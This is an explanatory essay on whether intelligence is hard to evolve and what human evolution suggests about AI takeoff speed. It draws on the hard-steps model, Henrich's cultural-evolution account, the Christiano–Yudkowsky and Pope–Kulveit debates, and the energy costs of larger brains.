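### Planets with nobody to ask

Because of an observer selection effect, we may learn nothing about how easily intelligence evolves from the fact that humans evolved. Shulman and Bostrom consider a scenario in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life. They compare it with one in which this takes so much luck that it happens on only one living planet in 10^1000. In both scenarios, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on a planet where it happened.

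Philosophers disagree about what we can infer from our own existence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from whichever group was created, so your existence alone leaves the odds even. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour possibilities with more people in them, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Applied to planets, self-indication makes it almost certain that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve. But it also implies that anyone who gives any chance to an infinite universe full of observers like themselves must become certain of it, which many people find unacceptable. Without self-indication, evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve has to come from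 the details of life's history.

One such detail is that intelligent life took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that it is suspicious for intelligence to have taken nearly as long to evolve as the planet stays habitable, because the speed of evolution has nothing to do with the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will evolve on very few planets, and mostly late. Carter therefore supposed that our history includes several "hard steps", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) describes as "against the odds in the available time".

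When several hard steps are all completed within a limited time, the time each one took doesn't show how hard it was. Suppose burglars have one hour to open two locks in sequence, and the first lock takes 10 hours on average and the second takes 100. Nearly all the burglars fail, but the few who succeed spend an average of about 20 minutes on each lock and have about 20 minutes left. When n hard steps are all completed in time, each step takes 1/(n + 1) of the available time on average, and the same share is left over on average. Earth has roughly one fifth of its habitable period left, which suggests about four hard steps.

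Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned this into a calculation. They assumed that each of four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) had a constant chance of happening once the previous one had. They assumed almost nothing about how long each takes, allowing average waits from a fraction of an hour to 10 billion billion years. Before they added dates from the fossil record, there was an 18 percent probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1 in 100 chance of producing intelligence. Adding the dates lowered that probability to 0.03 percent.

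The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The dates can rule out very short waits but can't distinguish a long wait from an immense one, so the estimate depends heavily on the longest wait the researchers allowed. A second independent origin would show that a given transition isn't extremely improbable, and multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. They suggest that complex cells, animals and humans each had to wait for a change in the planet, such as a buildup of oxygen, and then evolved fairly soon. They don't claim to have disproved Carter's hard-steps model. Hanson, who has long worked on Carter's model, replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* (Overcoming Bias) that their account leaves a coincidence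 unexplained. The big transitions are roughly evenly spaced, and the time Earth has left is about as long as the gaps between them, both of which the hard-steps model predicts. But it is hard to rule out a coincidence with only one planet to study.

### What crows and octopuses add

The number of hard steps matters less for the returns to intelligence than whether one of them lies between a clever animal and a human. If one does, hominin brains evolved mostly by luck, even though their path looks easy. Yudkowsky says the time since *Australopithecus* is too short for a hard step to be plausible. Shulman and Bostrom more cautiously conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A hard step can happen suddenly after a very long wait, so the answer depends on when the wait began. The table assumes four hard steps in a habitable period of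 5.5 billion years.

| What evolution was waiting from | Length of the wait | Chance that a hard step would come so soon |
|---|---|---|
| The split from chimpanzees | 6 million years | 0.4% |
| The first large-brained mammals and birds | about 35 million years | 2.5% |
| The first animals with brains | about 500 million years | 32% |

If a large-brained social animal was the main thing needed, humans evolved too soon after the first such animals for the step to look hard. The wait was much longer if any animal with a brain would have done, and the step could then easily have been a hard one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count from even earlier, the origin of sex 1.2 billion years ago, which makes intelligence look harder to evolve than a later start would.

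The model also assumes that progress is never lost. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) adds disasters that undo earlier steps. If disasters hit complex life harder than simple life, the hard steps cluster towards the present, and the last 500 million years could include some that nobody has noticed. In that case, the low percentages in the table would be underestimates.

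Crows, elephants and octopuses provide better evidence, because the selection effect doesn't apply to them. Our existence guarantees that our ancestors became intelligent, but people could have evolved on a planet where no other animal did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature, and several lineages of its descendants separately evolved memory, learning and tool use. A captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom take such cases as good evidence that evolving brains like these from simple nervous systems wasn't extremely hard.

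There is no such evidence beyond that level. In slides that MIRI hosts, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence also evolves fairly easily, there is a hard step between crows and humans, or the wormlike ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on. A crow's brain might also work in a way that doesn't scale, much as a chess program can't be scaled up into a scientist. Intelligence could also evolve easily without bringing high returns. The repeated appearance of clever animals shows that intelligence is often a net benefit up to about the level of a crow or an ape, but the returns could still be very low after that.

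Whales and dolphins are a difficult case for the high-returns view, since some have had large brains for many millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom note that they may be the exception among clever animals in lacking a limb or beak that can handle tools. A brilliant dolphin couldn't do much with an idea for a machine, or leave a machine behind for its grandchildren to improve.

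## The case that culture, not individual brainpower, made the difference

A hunter who thinks of a better harpoon can make one, and the hunter's grandchildren can copy and improve it. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, thinks this process did more for human success than any individual's brainpower.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. They are replying to the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologists Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who hold that people can live almost anywhere because they reason about cause and effect, and so can invent whatever they need in a new place. On that account, learning from others mainly lets people share the effort of inventing.

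### Starving where others lived well

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, sailed with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage. He had food for three years and an extensive library. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada, and when food ran short the crew set out on foot. All of them died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903 and sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from animal skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds. His expedition survived and became the first to get through the passage.

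These skills are hard to guess. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow, smell the hole to check that the seal still used it, and tether a bit of down over the opening. Then he stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The Inuit of the region had no springy wood, so they made short bows from driftwood, horn and antler, and lashed a web of sinew to the back. Other peoples glued the sinew on, but glue would probably have failed in the damp cold.

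Explorers have repeated this accidental experiment elsewhere. Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, describe Robert Burke's attempt to cross Australia from south to north in 1860. Burke left his base camp with three companions, several camels and 12 weeks of food, but the food ran short on the way back. Only one of the four, John King, survived. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* reports that the Yandruwandha, the local Aboriginal people, kept him alive for months. They knew how to prepare nardoo, a fern that is poisonous without the right treatment. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich said that camels escaped from one such expedition and that central Australia now has many feral ones. Unlike the explorers, camels can survive there without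 being taught, partly because they can smell water a mile away.

Franklin's expedition is weaker evidence than Henrich and his colleagues suggest, because more than a hundred men had to find food in a place where the Netsilik lived in small groups, and lead from their tinned food may have poisoned them. Burke's party of four is a better example. But both cases compare people with the same kind of brain and different knowledge, so they show how much knowledge matters and can't show how much brains matter. Brains do matter, since a chimpanzee that spent two winters with the Netsilik would not have learned to sew a parka.

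### A recipe nobody could explain

Cassava, a starchy root that feeds more than 500 million people, contains compounds that release cyanide. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints Henrich's account of how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make it safe. Women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid from the fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. This takes about a quarter of their day.

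Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent vomiting, but enough cyanide would remain to damage the nerves and the thyroid over many years. A mother who experimented and dropped the steps that seemed useless would save hours of work, but her family would fall ill long afterwards, and she would have little chance of finding out why. Henrich concludes that natural selection often favoured people who trusted inherited practice over their own judgement.

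Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the copying is so blind. The early steps take the most effort and have an obvious benefit, while the final wait takes hardly any effort. Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich relied on, told them that the wait also gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that the Tukanoans prefer. Mercier and Morin concede that people may like the taste only because they grew up with it. Even so, their objection makes cassava fairly weak evidence for blind faith, though it is still good evidence for the more modest claim that a community can have a technique no single member would have worked out.

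Such a technique can develop gradually. Fogarty and Hoyle (2026), in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, model a simpler treatment with four steps. From published measurements, they estimate that peeling removes at least 50 percent of the cyanide present, soaking 31 percent and boiling 45 percent. Grating removes none by itself, but they assume that it raises the share removed by soaking to 41 percent.

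| Steps in use | Cyanide left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Peeling | 50% |
| Peeling and grating | 50% |
| Peeling and soaking | 34.5% |
| Peeling, grating and soaking | 29.5% |
| All four | 16.2% |

A community could add the four steps in 24 orders. On these figures, every step helps as soon as it is added in 12 of them, and in the other 12 grating comes before soaking and at first brings no benefit. Fogarty and Hoyle stress that the values are only for demonstration. A real household can't see how much cyanide is left in its bread. Henrich suggested to Patel that people notice which families look healthier and have more children, and copy everything those families do, including their recipes. He thinks this might take a thousand years if the benefit is small. People get hurt in the meantime, as happened after cassava reached Africa, where many people ate it without the full treatment and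 developed goitre.

### Knowledge in the population

In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in northwest Greenland. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. Afterwards nobody knew how to make kayaks, bows or the three-pronged spears that Inuit used for fishing. Boyd and colleagues point out that people still remembered these tools and that the streams were full of fish, yet nobody reinvented the tools for about 40 years. Inuit from Baffin Island brought them back around 1862, and the population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. This is stronger evidence than the lost explorers provide, because the Polar Inuit knew the Arctic well and knew which tools they lacked.

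Being able to copy good ideas with little effort isn't enough to make a species better off. Suppose that working out for yourself where to hunt brings in 10 units of food but takes effort worth 4, for a net gain of 6. The first person to copy a neighbour gains nearly 10, so copying spreads. As it does, more people copy other copiers, and their information is more often out of date because the animals have moved. Copying keeps spreading until its average gain has also dropped to 6, and by then the population is no better off than it was before anyone copied.

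Copying raises the average only if it also helps people produce better information. Boyd and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. People can think for themselves when the answer is easy to find and copy when it isn't. Each generation can start improving a bow where its parents stopped. People can also choose whom to copy. An archer who copies the shape of a bow from the best bowmaker in the village and the sinew plaiting from the best hunter in the next village may end up with a better bow than either of theirs, without understanding why it works.

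If techniques improve this way, many users should be unable to explain them. In Fiji, women avoid certain toxic fish during pregnancy. They agree on which fish to avoid but give quite different reasons. According to Henrich, researchers who questioned Hadza bowmakers in Tanzania found that the bowmakers understood some of the mechanics but couldn't say what would happen with a different wood. This fits the cultural account but doesn't rule out the rival one. Someone may have understood the bow very well when it was new, and the explanation may have been lost because users didn't need it.

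Culture also supplies the tools people think with. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) uses numbers as an example. Many societies counted "1, 2, 3, many", and a child who has learned fractions and decimals can solve problems that the cleverest adults in those societies could not have solved. Henrich and Muthukrishna call a connected population that stores and recombines such knowledge a collective brain. Culture's influence on thinking makes individual brainpower harder to measure, because part of what looks like a better brain comes from better education.

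### What individual brains still contribute

Henrich, Boyd and Richerson accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they argue that this is not "sufficient" to explain human success. Henrich and Muthukrishna also accept that the human lineage gained about 56 billion neurons over some 2 million years. They think natural selection favoured the extra neurons because they helped people learn from and teach one another, rather than solve problems alone.

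Two other studies support this middle position. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple computer learners build virtual artefacts. Human reasoning was important for producing innovations, but groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time. Miu and Morgan (2020), in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, simulated populations facing tasks of varying difficulty. On hard tasks, the populations that did best were made up of highly intelligent individuals who seldom innovated and mostly recombined what others already knew.

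Henrich sometimes goes further. He told Patel that Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and that those people may have been less able individually. The second claim is speculation, and brain size is poor evidence for it, as the pilot whales showed.

The more careful version of the argument is compatible with high returns to intelligence. If an animal that learns well gains little when its neighbours know nothing, but a great deal when they know how to make boats, the return to a better brain depends on how much there is to learn. For most of the history of animals, there was very little. An AI system trained on millions of books has far more to learn from. People who accept most of Henrich's account therefore still disagree about what it implies for AI.

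### Steps from zero to one

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), objects to the idea that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. In his view, humans differ from chimpanzees mainly because they have symbolic language and technology that accumulates. Each was a step from nothing to something, which can happen only once. Now that people have some physics, for example, they can only improve it. He adds that both steps happened mostly through culture, between early and modern humans, so we shouldn't expect a better design for one machine to produce a comparable leap. He concludes that a sudden takeoff by a single AI is unlikely.

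Vinding's supporting evidence comes from chess. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997. A human beginner has an Elo rating of around 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would score around 3,600, which would put the best human much closer to perfect play than to a beginner.

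That result shows that human ability covers a wide range, at least in chess. But a game with perfect moves has a ceiling, so the gap at the top can't grow very large. Nobody has found a similar ceiling for designing drugs or computer chips. (Vinding himself says that chess doesn't reflect all relevant tasks.)

A deeper problem with the argument about unrepeatable steps is that other first steps may remain, even though language can't be invented for the first time twice. A chimpanzee could not have listed language among the things its species lacked, and people may likewise be unable to name some of what they lack. We can already identify some candidates, such as the ability to copy a trained mind exactly. Vinding is more convincing when he says that humans, unlike chimpanzees, can reason in general terms about minds more capable than their own. That gives people a better chance of understanding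 what such a mind does, but it doesn't limit how fast the mind improves.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take a similar view of human history, arguing that each earlier intelligence explosion created a new social unit of thought. Language let knowledge build up without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of the thinking into institutions. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though the scribes who kept the accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can split into copies, divide up a task and recombine the results.

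They also find social thinking inside single models. In earlier work with colleagues, they reported that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate among several points of view, and that encouraging this made the models more accurate.

This finding supports the claim that good reasoning resembles an argument among several people. But it weakens Evans and colleagues' forecast that the next explosion will not come from a "single mind". If one model can contain a society, one company could own that society, and it might grow very quickly. Evans and colleagues make a good case that intelligence is social, but their history is only a loose guide to the separate question of whether its growth will be gradual or widely shared.

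### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in 2018 that the jump from chimpanzees to humans doesn't predict a jump in AI, because evolution selected for surviving offspring, not scientific ability. A chimpanzee with slightly more talent for culture would hardly have benefited. Most of the gains from passing on knowledge go to the group and to later generations, and natural selection doesn't favor traits for their future benefits. Usefulness, which wasn't being selected for, could therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so they should get a mildly useful system before a very useful one.

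Christiano's "slow" takeoff was still fast by ordinary standards. He expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said Christiano had shown that the two processes differ, but not that the difference would make progress smooth. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of human "brain tech" but far less than 10 percent of human impact on the world. Evolution can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, so he argued that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have made a huge range of new abilities possible. He thought AI developers might come across a similar change.

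Yudkowsky is right that such a change exists, but on Henrich's account its effects took a very long time to build up. *Homo sapiens* had existed for some 300,000 years before anyone farmed, and the first farmers were about as far from being able to land on the Moon as chimpanzees are. This slow start may not be reassuring about AI. When humans first became able to learn from a large body of knowledge, their descendants still had to create it, whereas a machine that crossed the same threshold would already have it available. But language models have had access to that knowledge from the beginning, so their developers have always selected for the ability to use it, as Christiano's argument requires.

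Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned whether developers will find every simple, powerful change early. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Ngo also doubted that anyone would have predicted large benefits from culture in chimpanzees before seeing an example. If developers overlook an idea while computing power grows, finding it later could cause a bigger jump than finding it early would have. Developers may also select for whatever is easy to measure and get other abilities as a side effect, much as evolution did.

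Christiano reasonably answers part of this by arguing that developers don't need to be brilliant to make progress smoother than evolution did, as long as they keep testing for usefulness and keep what works. Ngo's point about side effects is harder to answer, because even developers who notice good ideas quickly could select steadily for one ability and still be surprised by another. Ngo himself moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

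### Learning that dies with the learner

Some people fear a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas and the methods that kept it safe stop working. They often cite human evolution as a precedent. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), gives a more specific reason to set the human case aside.

Pope starts from how much an animal learns in its lifetime and how little of that survives it. He supposes that a brain makes two small updates per second over a generation of 20 years:

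2 updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates

By this count, evolution makes one update per generation. In most species, everything the brain has learned is lost at death. If culture saves even one part in 10,000 of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope argues that humans took off because they found a way around this enormous waste. AI developers waste nothing comparable, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than training millions of small ones and deleting them.

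The figures are very rough, because an update to a brain and a generation of natural selection are different things, and the one part in 10,000 is an assumption. But the ratio is so large that it could be off by a factor of a thousand and Pope's point would still hold. He thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI systems speed up AI research or collect their own training data, though he expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans.

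In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit replied to Pope that other animals also pass on some of what they learn or build. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In some movement areas of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. Kulveit takes this as a sign that a lot of behaviour could pass between generations. If animals could already pass things on in these ways, it is strange that they hadn't already gained so large a benefit from it.

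Kulveit proposes instead that cultural practices themselves began to evolve once each practice spread, on average, to more than one new brain, and that this second kind of evolution soon led to things like trade and the use of fire. He imagines a world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that makes the user much fitter. An animal there might easily be able to remember 128 bits but never come across the right string. Progress in such a world would be abrupt, and passing information between generations more effectively wouldn't help.

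One commenter answered that without symbolic language, none of the channels animals use can carry general knowledge about the world. This is a good defence of Pope's claim that something important was missing. But it also supports much of Kulveit's case, because language could have appeared fairly suddenly and then made many other things possible.

Kulveit also questioned whether AI avoids the waste that occurs when an animal dies and its learning is lost. If you explained something new to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, the explanation was lost when you opened a new chat. Pope is right about training, but AI systems get a great deal of their experience after training, while people are using them. Whatever they learn then and don't keep is lost in much the same way as an animal's learning. A reliable way to save and share that experience could therefore bring a large gain, though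 nobody can infer its size from the human example.

### Where the three views can be tested

The low-returns, biological-limits and cultural views overlap, and supporters of each could accept much of the others' evidence. The views differ most clearly in what they predict will happen when only one factor changes.

| What changes | If returns are low | If biology held high returns back | If culture made the difference |
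|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tissue becomes cheaper to feed | Brains grow little | Brains grow, and ability rises with them | Brains grow most where others have useful things to teach |
| An animal has a larger brain but the same upbringing | Little added ability | Much added ability, even alone | Added ability mainly in learning from others |
| A species copies skills more accurately | Little lasting benefit | Some benefit, within the limits of its brain | Knowledge starts to accumulate |
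| A population grows but its brains stay the same | New ideas soon become scarce | Innovation rises modestly | Innovation rises strongly if people are well connected |
| AI systems become more capable, or share more of what they learn | Both gains shrink quickly | Greater capability helps most | Sharing helps most |

The two changes in the last row are hard to separate in human history, because brains and culture grew together for most of the past 2 million years. AI developers can isolate each change by keeping a model fixed while many copies build on one another's work, or by giving a stronger model the same task without access to what earlier systems learned.

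## What a larger brain costs

A species can stop evolving larger brains because brain tissue needs too much energy or because extra ability would do the animal too little good. Fossil skulls can't show which, so biologists compare animals that differ in how easily they can supply that energy, and check whether larger brains evolve where supplying it is easier.

Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022) report in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* that the adult human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 to 25 percent of its energy at rest. An animal can't save energy by switching its brain off for a while, because even a short interruption in the energy supply can do permanent damage. Fuel made from body fat covers only 60 to 70 percent of the brain's needs.

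### Hours of feeding

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated how long a primate would have to eat each day to support a given brain. They took the cost of neurons to be 6 kilocalories a day per billion, and estimated from 11 species how much energy a primate of a given weight gets from an hour of feeding. If intake has to match use, then

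hours of feeding per day = (70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N) / (25.4 × M^0.526)

where M is body mass in kilograms and N is the number of neurons in billions. The body's needs grow faster with size than hourly intake does, so large primates run short of time.

| Hours of feeding per day | Most neurons a primate could afford | Body mass at that maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 billion | 8 kg |
| 8 | 53 billion | 24 kg |
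| 10 | 113 billion | 64 kg |

A gorilla has about 33 billion neurons and weighs about 125 kilograms. With those values, the formula gives 8.8 hours of feeding a day. Real gorillas average nearly 8 hours and sometimes reach 10. For its brain to make up 2 percent of its body mass, as ours does, a gorilla would need another 122 billion neurons and more than two extra hours of feeding a day.

The gorilla needs most of that feeding time to fuel its body, though. By the formula, its body uses about 2,600 kilocalories a day and its brain about 200. A gorilla half as heavy could have twice as many neurons without spending more time eating. Feeding time therefore explains why no ape has both a gorilla's bulk and a human's brain, but not why gorillas evolved the bulk. Perhaps a large body was more useful to them than extra neurons, in which case the low benefit of those neurons mattered as much as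 the energy they required.

On a gorilla-like diet, a human with 86 billion neurons would have to eat for more than 9 hours a day. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that *Homo erectus* probably escaped this limit by cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and easier to digest. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that their estimate of hourly energy intake comes from primates that live mostly on plants, whereas early hominins also ate meat and fat. The result is quite sensitive to this estimate. If meat raised the energy from an hour of feeding by a fifth, a 65-kilogram human would need less than 8 hours a day, about the same as a gorilla. Some improvement in diet was probably necessary, but it needn't have been cooking.

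### Slow childhoods and small families

The brain's share of the energy budget is much larger in children than in adults. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) uses brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain consumes from birth to adulthood. At birth, the brain uses the equivalent of 52.5 percent of the body's resting energy in boys and 59.8 percent in girls. Its share peaks in childhood at about 66 percent of resting energy, which is more than 40 percent of all the energy the child uses in a day. Children gain weight most slowly at the age when the brain's demand is highest, and their growth speeds up as that demand falls.

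That pattern suggests that the body slows its growth to supply the brain with energy, but many other things also change around age five. In *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?*, Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022) found that blood flow to the brain peaked at 5.6 years in a sample of 82 people, shortly after the age when children are leanest. Yet among the 42 children in the sample, those with unusually high blood flow for their age were no leaner than the rest. The sample was small and the study did not follow the same children over time, so it could have missed a real trade-off. So far, the evidence for a trade-off comes from comparing averages across ages.

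Slow growth delays reproduction. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, found that mammals with larger brains have fewer offspring per year, and that their longer lives don't fully make up for it. They infer that each lineage has a "gray ceiling", a brain size beyond which populations recover too slowly from disasters to survive for long. If a drought kills half of a population, survivors that increase by 5 percent a year make up the loss in about 14 years. At 1 percent a year they need about 70, so a drought like this every 50 years would shrink the population over time.

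A ceiling of this kind could hide high returns to intelligence, because cleverer individuals might do better than their neighbours in every generation and the lineage might still die out in the next bad century. Isler and van Schaik tentatively put the ceiling for ape brains at 600 to 700 millilitres. *From fossils to mind* gives an average of about 600 for *Homo habilis*, one of the earliest members of our genus, so hominins seem to have reached the ceiling and then far exceeded it.

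Isler and van Schaik think our ancestors got past this limit because mothers had help. When fathers, grandmothers or others bring food, a mother can raise slow-growing children without spacing them so far apart. Across mammals, species whose mothers get more help tend to have larger brains. But among monkeys, which are closer to us, the extra energy goes into having more babies, and species with helpers have smaller brains than the others. Isler and van Schaik explain this by noting that monkey helpers mostly carry infants and seldom feed them, and that much of a monkey's brain grows before birth, when helpers can do little. Both explanations are plausible, but Isler and van Schaik proposed them after seeing the result.

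Birth also limits brain size, because the human pelvis has to suit upright walking as well as childbirth. Human babies partly avoid this problem by being born with brains less than a third of the adult size, so most of the brain's growth, and most of the energy it needs, comes after birth.

### Whether a smaller gut paid for the brain

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis. Humans seemed to use about as much energy at rest as other mammals of their size, so if the brain used more, something else had to use less. The human gut is small for a primate of our weight, and gut tissue also uses a lot of energy. Aiello and Wheeler suggested that better food allowed the gut to shrink and that the energy saved went to the brain. In a sample of 18 monkeys and apes, species with larger guts tended to have smaller brains.

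In *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) compared organs from a larger sample of 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. After correcting for body mass without fat, they found no trade-off between gut and brain, but they did find that mammals with more body fat had smaller brains. Fat takes little energy to maintain, but carrying it makes an animal slower to escape a predator. Isler and van Schaik think most mammals survive lean seasons either by storing fat or by being clever enough to find other food.

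Navarrete and colleagues refuted the hypothesis as a general rule for mammals, but a smaller gut could still have freed energy for a larger brain in humans. A bigger difficulty is that humans seem to use more energy per day than any of the great apes. Herman Pontzer and colleagues published measurements showing this in 2016, and Heldstab and colleagues put the difference at up to 800 kilocalories. *The aorta in humans and African great apes* reports that the base of the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, is wider in humans than in chimpanzees and gorillas of comparable weight, which is consistent with higher energy use.

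The older belief that humans and chimpanzees burn energy at the same rate rested on poor data. Isler and van Schaik re-examined a study of 27 chimpanzees and found that most were under three years old. After allowing for differences in body fat, they estimated that a chimpanzee uses 1,080 to 1,250 kilocalories a day at rest, compared with 1,230 to 1,500 for a person with the same amount of lean tissue.

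A human has about 53 billion more neurons than a gorilla, and at 6 kilocalories a day per billion, they use about 320 kilocalories a day. A larger energy budget could supply all of that without any savings from a smaller gut. If hominins gained the extra energy by being better at getting food, the larger brain brought in the energy it used, and the returns to ability were high. But some of the energy may have come from more efficient walking or from sharing food, and nobody has worked out how much.

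### Guppies bred for bigger brains

Comparisons between species can't show whether a larger brain causes the differences that go with it. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues came closer to a causal test by breeding guppies for brain size. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* describes how they split each of three separate populations of 75 pairs into a line bred for large brains and a line bred for small ones. They could weigh a fish's brain only after killing it, so they let every pair breed at least twice first. They then kept the offspring of the pairs whose brains were largest or smallest for their body length.

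After two generations of selection, the large-brained lines had brains about 9 percent larger than the small-brained lines. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* gives a difference of 15.4 percent by the fifth generation, and 11.9 percent more neurons. In the first results, published in 2013, large-brained females did better at learning to tell two symbols from four to get food. The gut was about 20 percent smaller in large-brained males and 8 percent smaller in large-brained females, as Aiello and Wheeler would have predicted. Large-brained pairs also had about 19 percent fewer young in their first brood.

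The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that the test showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, defended it. Results from the same lines since then have been mixed:

- Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female.
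- In artificial streams with a predatory fish, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but large-brained males did not.
- Large-brained fish were no keener to feed and digested their food no better, and the females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks.
- In a test where the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size made no difference to the learning strategy that 96 females used.
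- Heldstab and colleagues report that large-brained guppies have a weaker immune response.

The experiment is strong evidence that larger brains have drawbacks for guppies, since the fish shared the same tanks and food and differed mainly in how they had been bred. It is also some evidence that larger brains improve cognition, though only on certain tasks. Whether the added ability is worth the lost offspring depends on where the fish lives. It can't be worth much in a tank with free food and no predators, but it might be worth the loss in a stream full of predators, at least for females.

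How far this applies to other animals is unclear. Aiello, whose hypothesis the result supports, told National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies" and wanted to see similar work in mice. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* (2022) later reported a similar study in mice. Mice bred for a high resting metabolism had larger guts and learned better than other mice, but their brains were no larger. In these mice, a greater energy supply went with better learning, without a trade-off with gut size.

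### Longer wires

A larger brain needs more food, takes longer to grow and reduces the number of offspring an animal has. Physical limits can also make each addition to the brain less useful, which would lower the cognitive return on a larger brain.

Signals have farther to travel in a larger brain. A thicker axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, is faster, but Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains that doubling its width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40 percent. Doubling the speed would take about four times the width and energy. Axons don't thicken enough to make up for the longer distances, so large brains are slower. They also have fewer connections between distant regions, relative to their size, and wiring takes up a larger share of their volume.

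How many neurons a larger brain adds depends on the type of brain. When brain mass doubles in a rodent lineage, the number of neurons rises by only about 60 percent, because the neurons also get bigger. Primate neurons hardly grow, so doubling the mass roughly doubles the number. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 45 kilograms. A change in how brains are built can therefore greatly improve what extra tissue can do.

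Neurons can't keep shrinking, though. They fire by opening channels in their membranes, and heat sometimes opens a channel at random. One accidental opening makes no difference in a thick axon but can set off a false signal in a very thin one. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that the thinnest axons in the brain probably misfire about six times a second, and that slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second.

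A larger brain is also harder to cool. At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, a human brain gives off about 25 watts, and one with twice the neurons would give off about 50. A head of the same shape and twice the volume would have only about 60 percent more surface, so the blood would have to carry away more of the heat.

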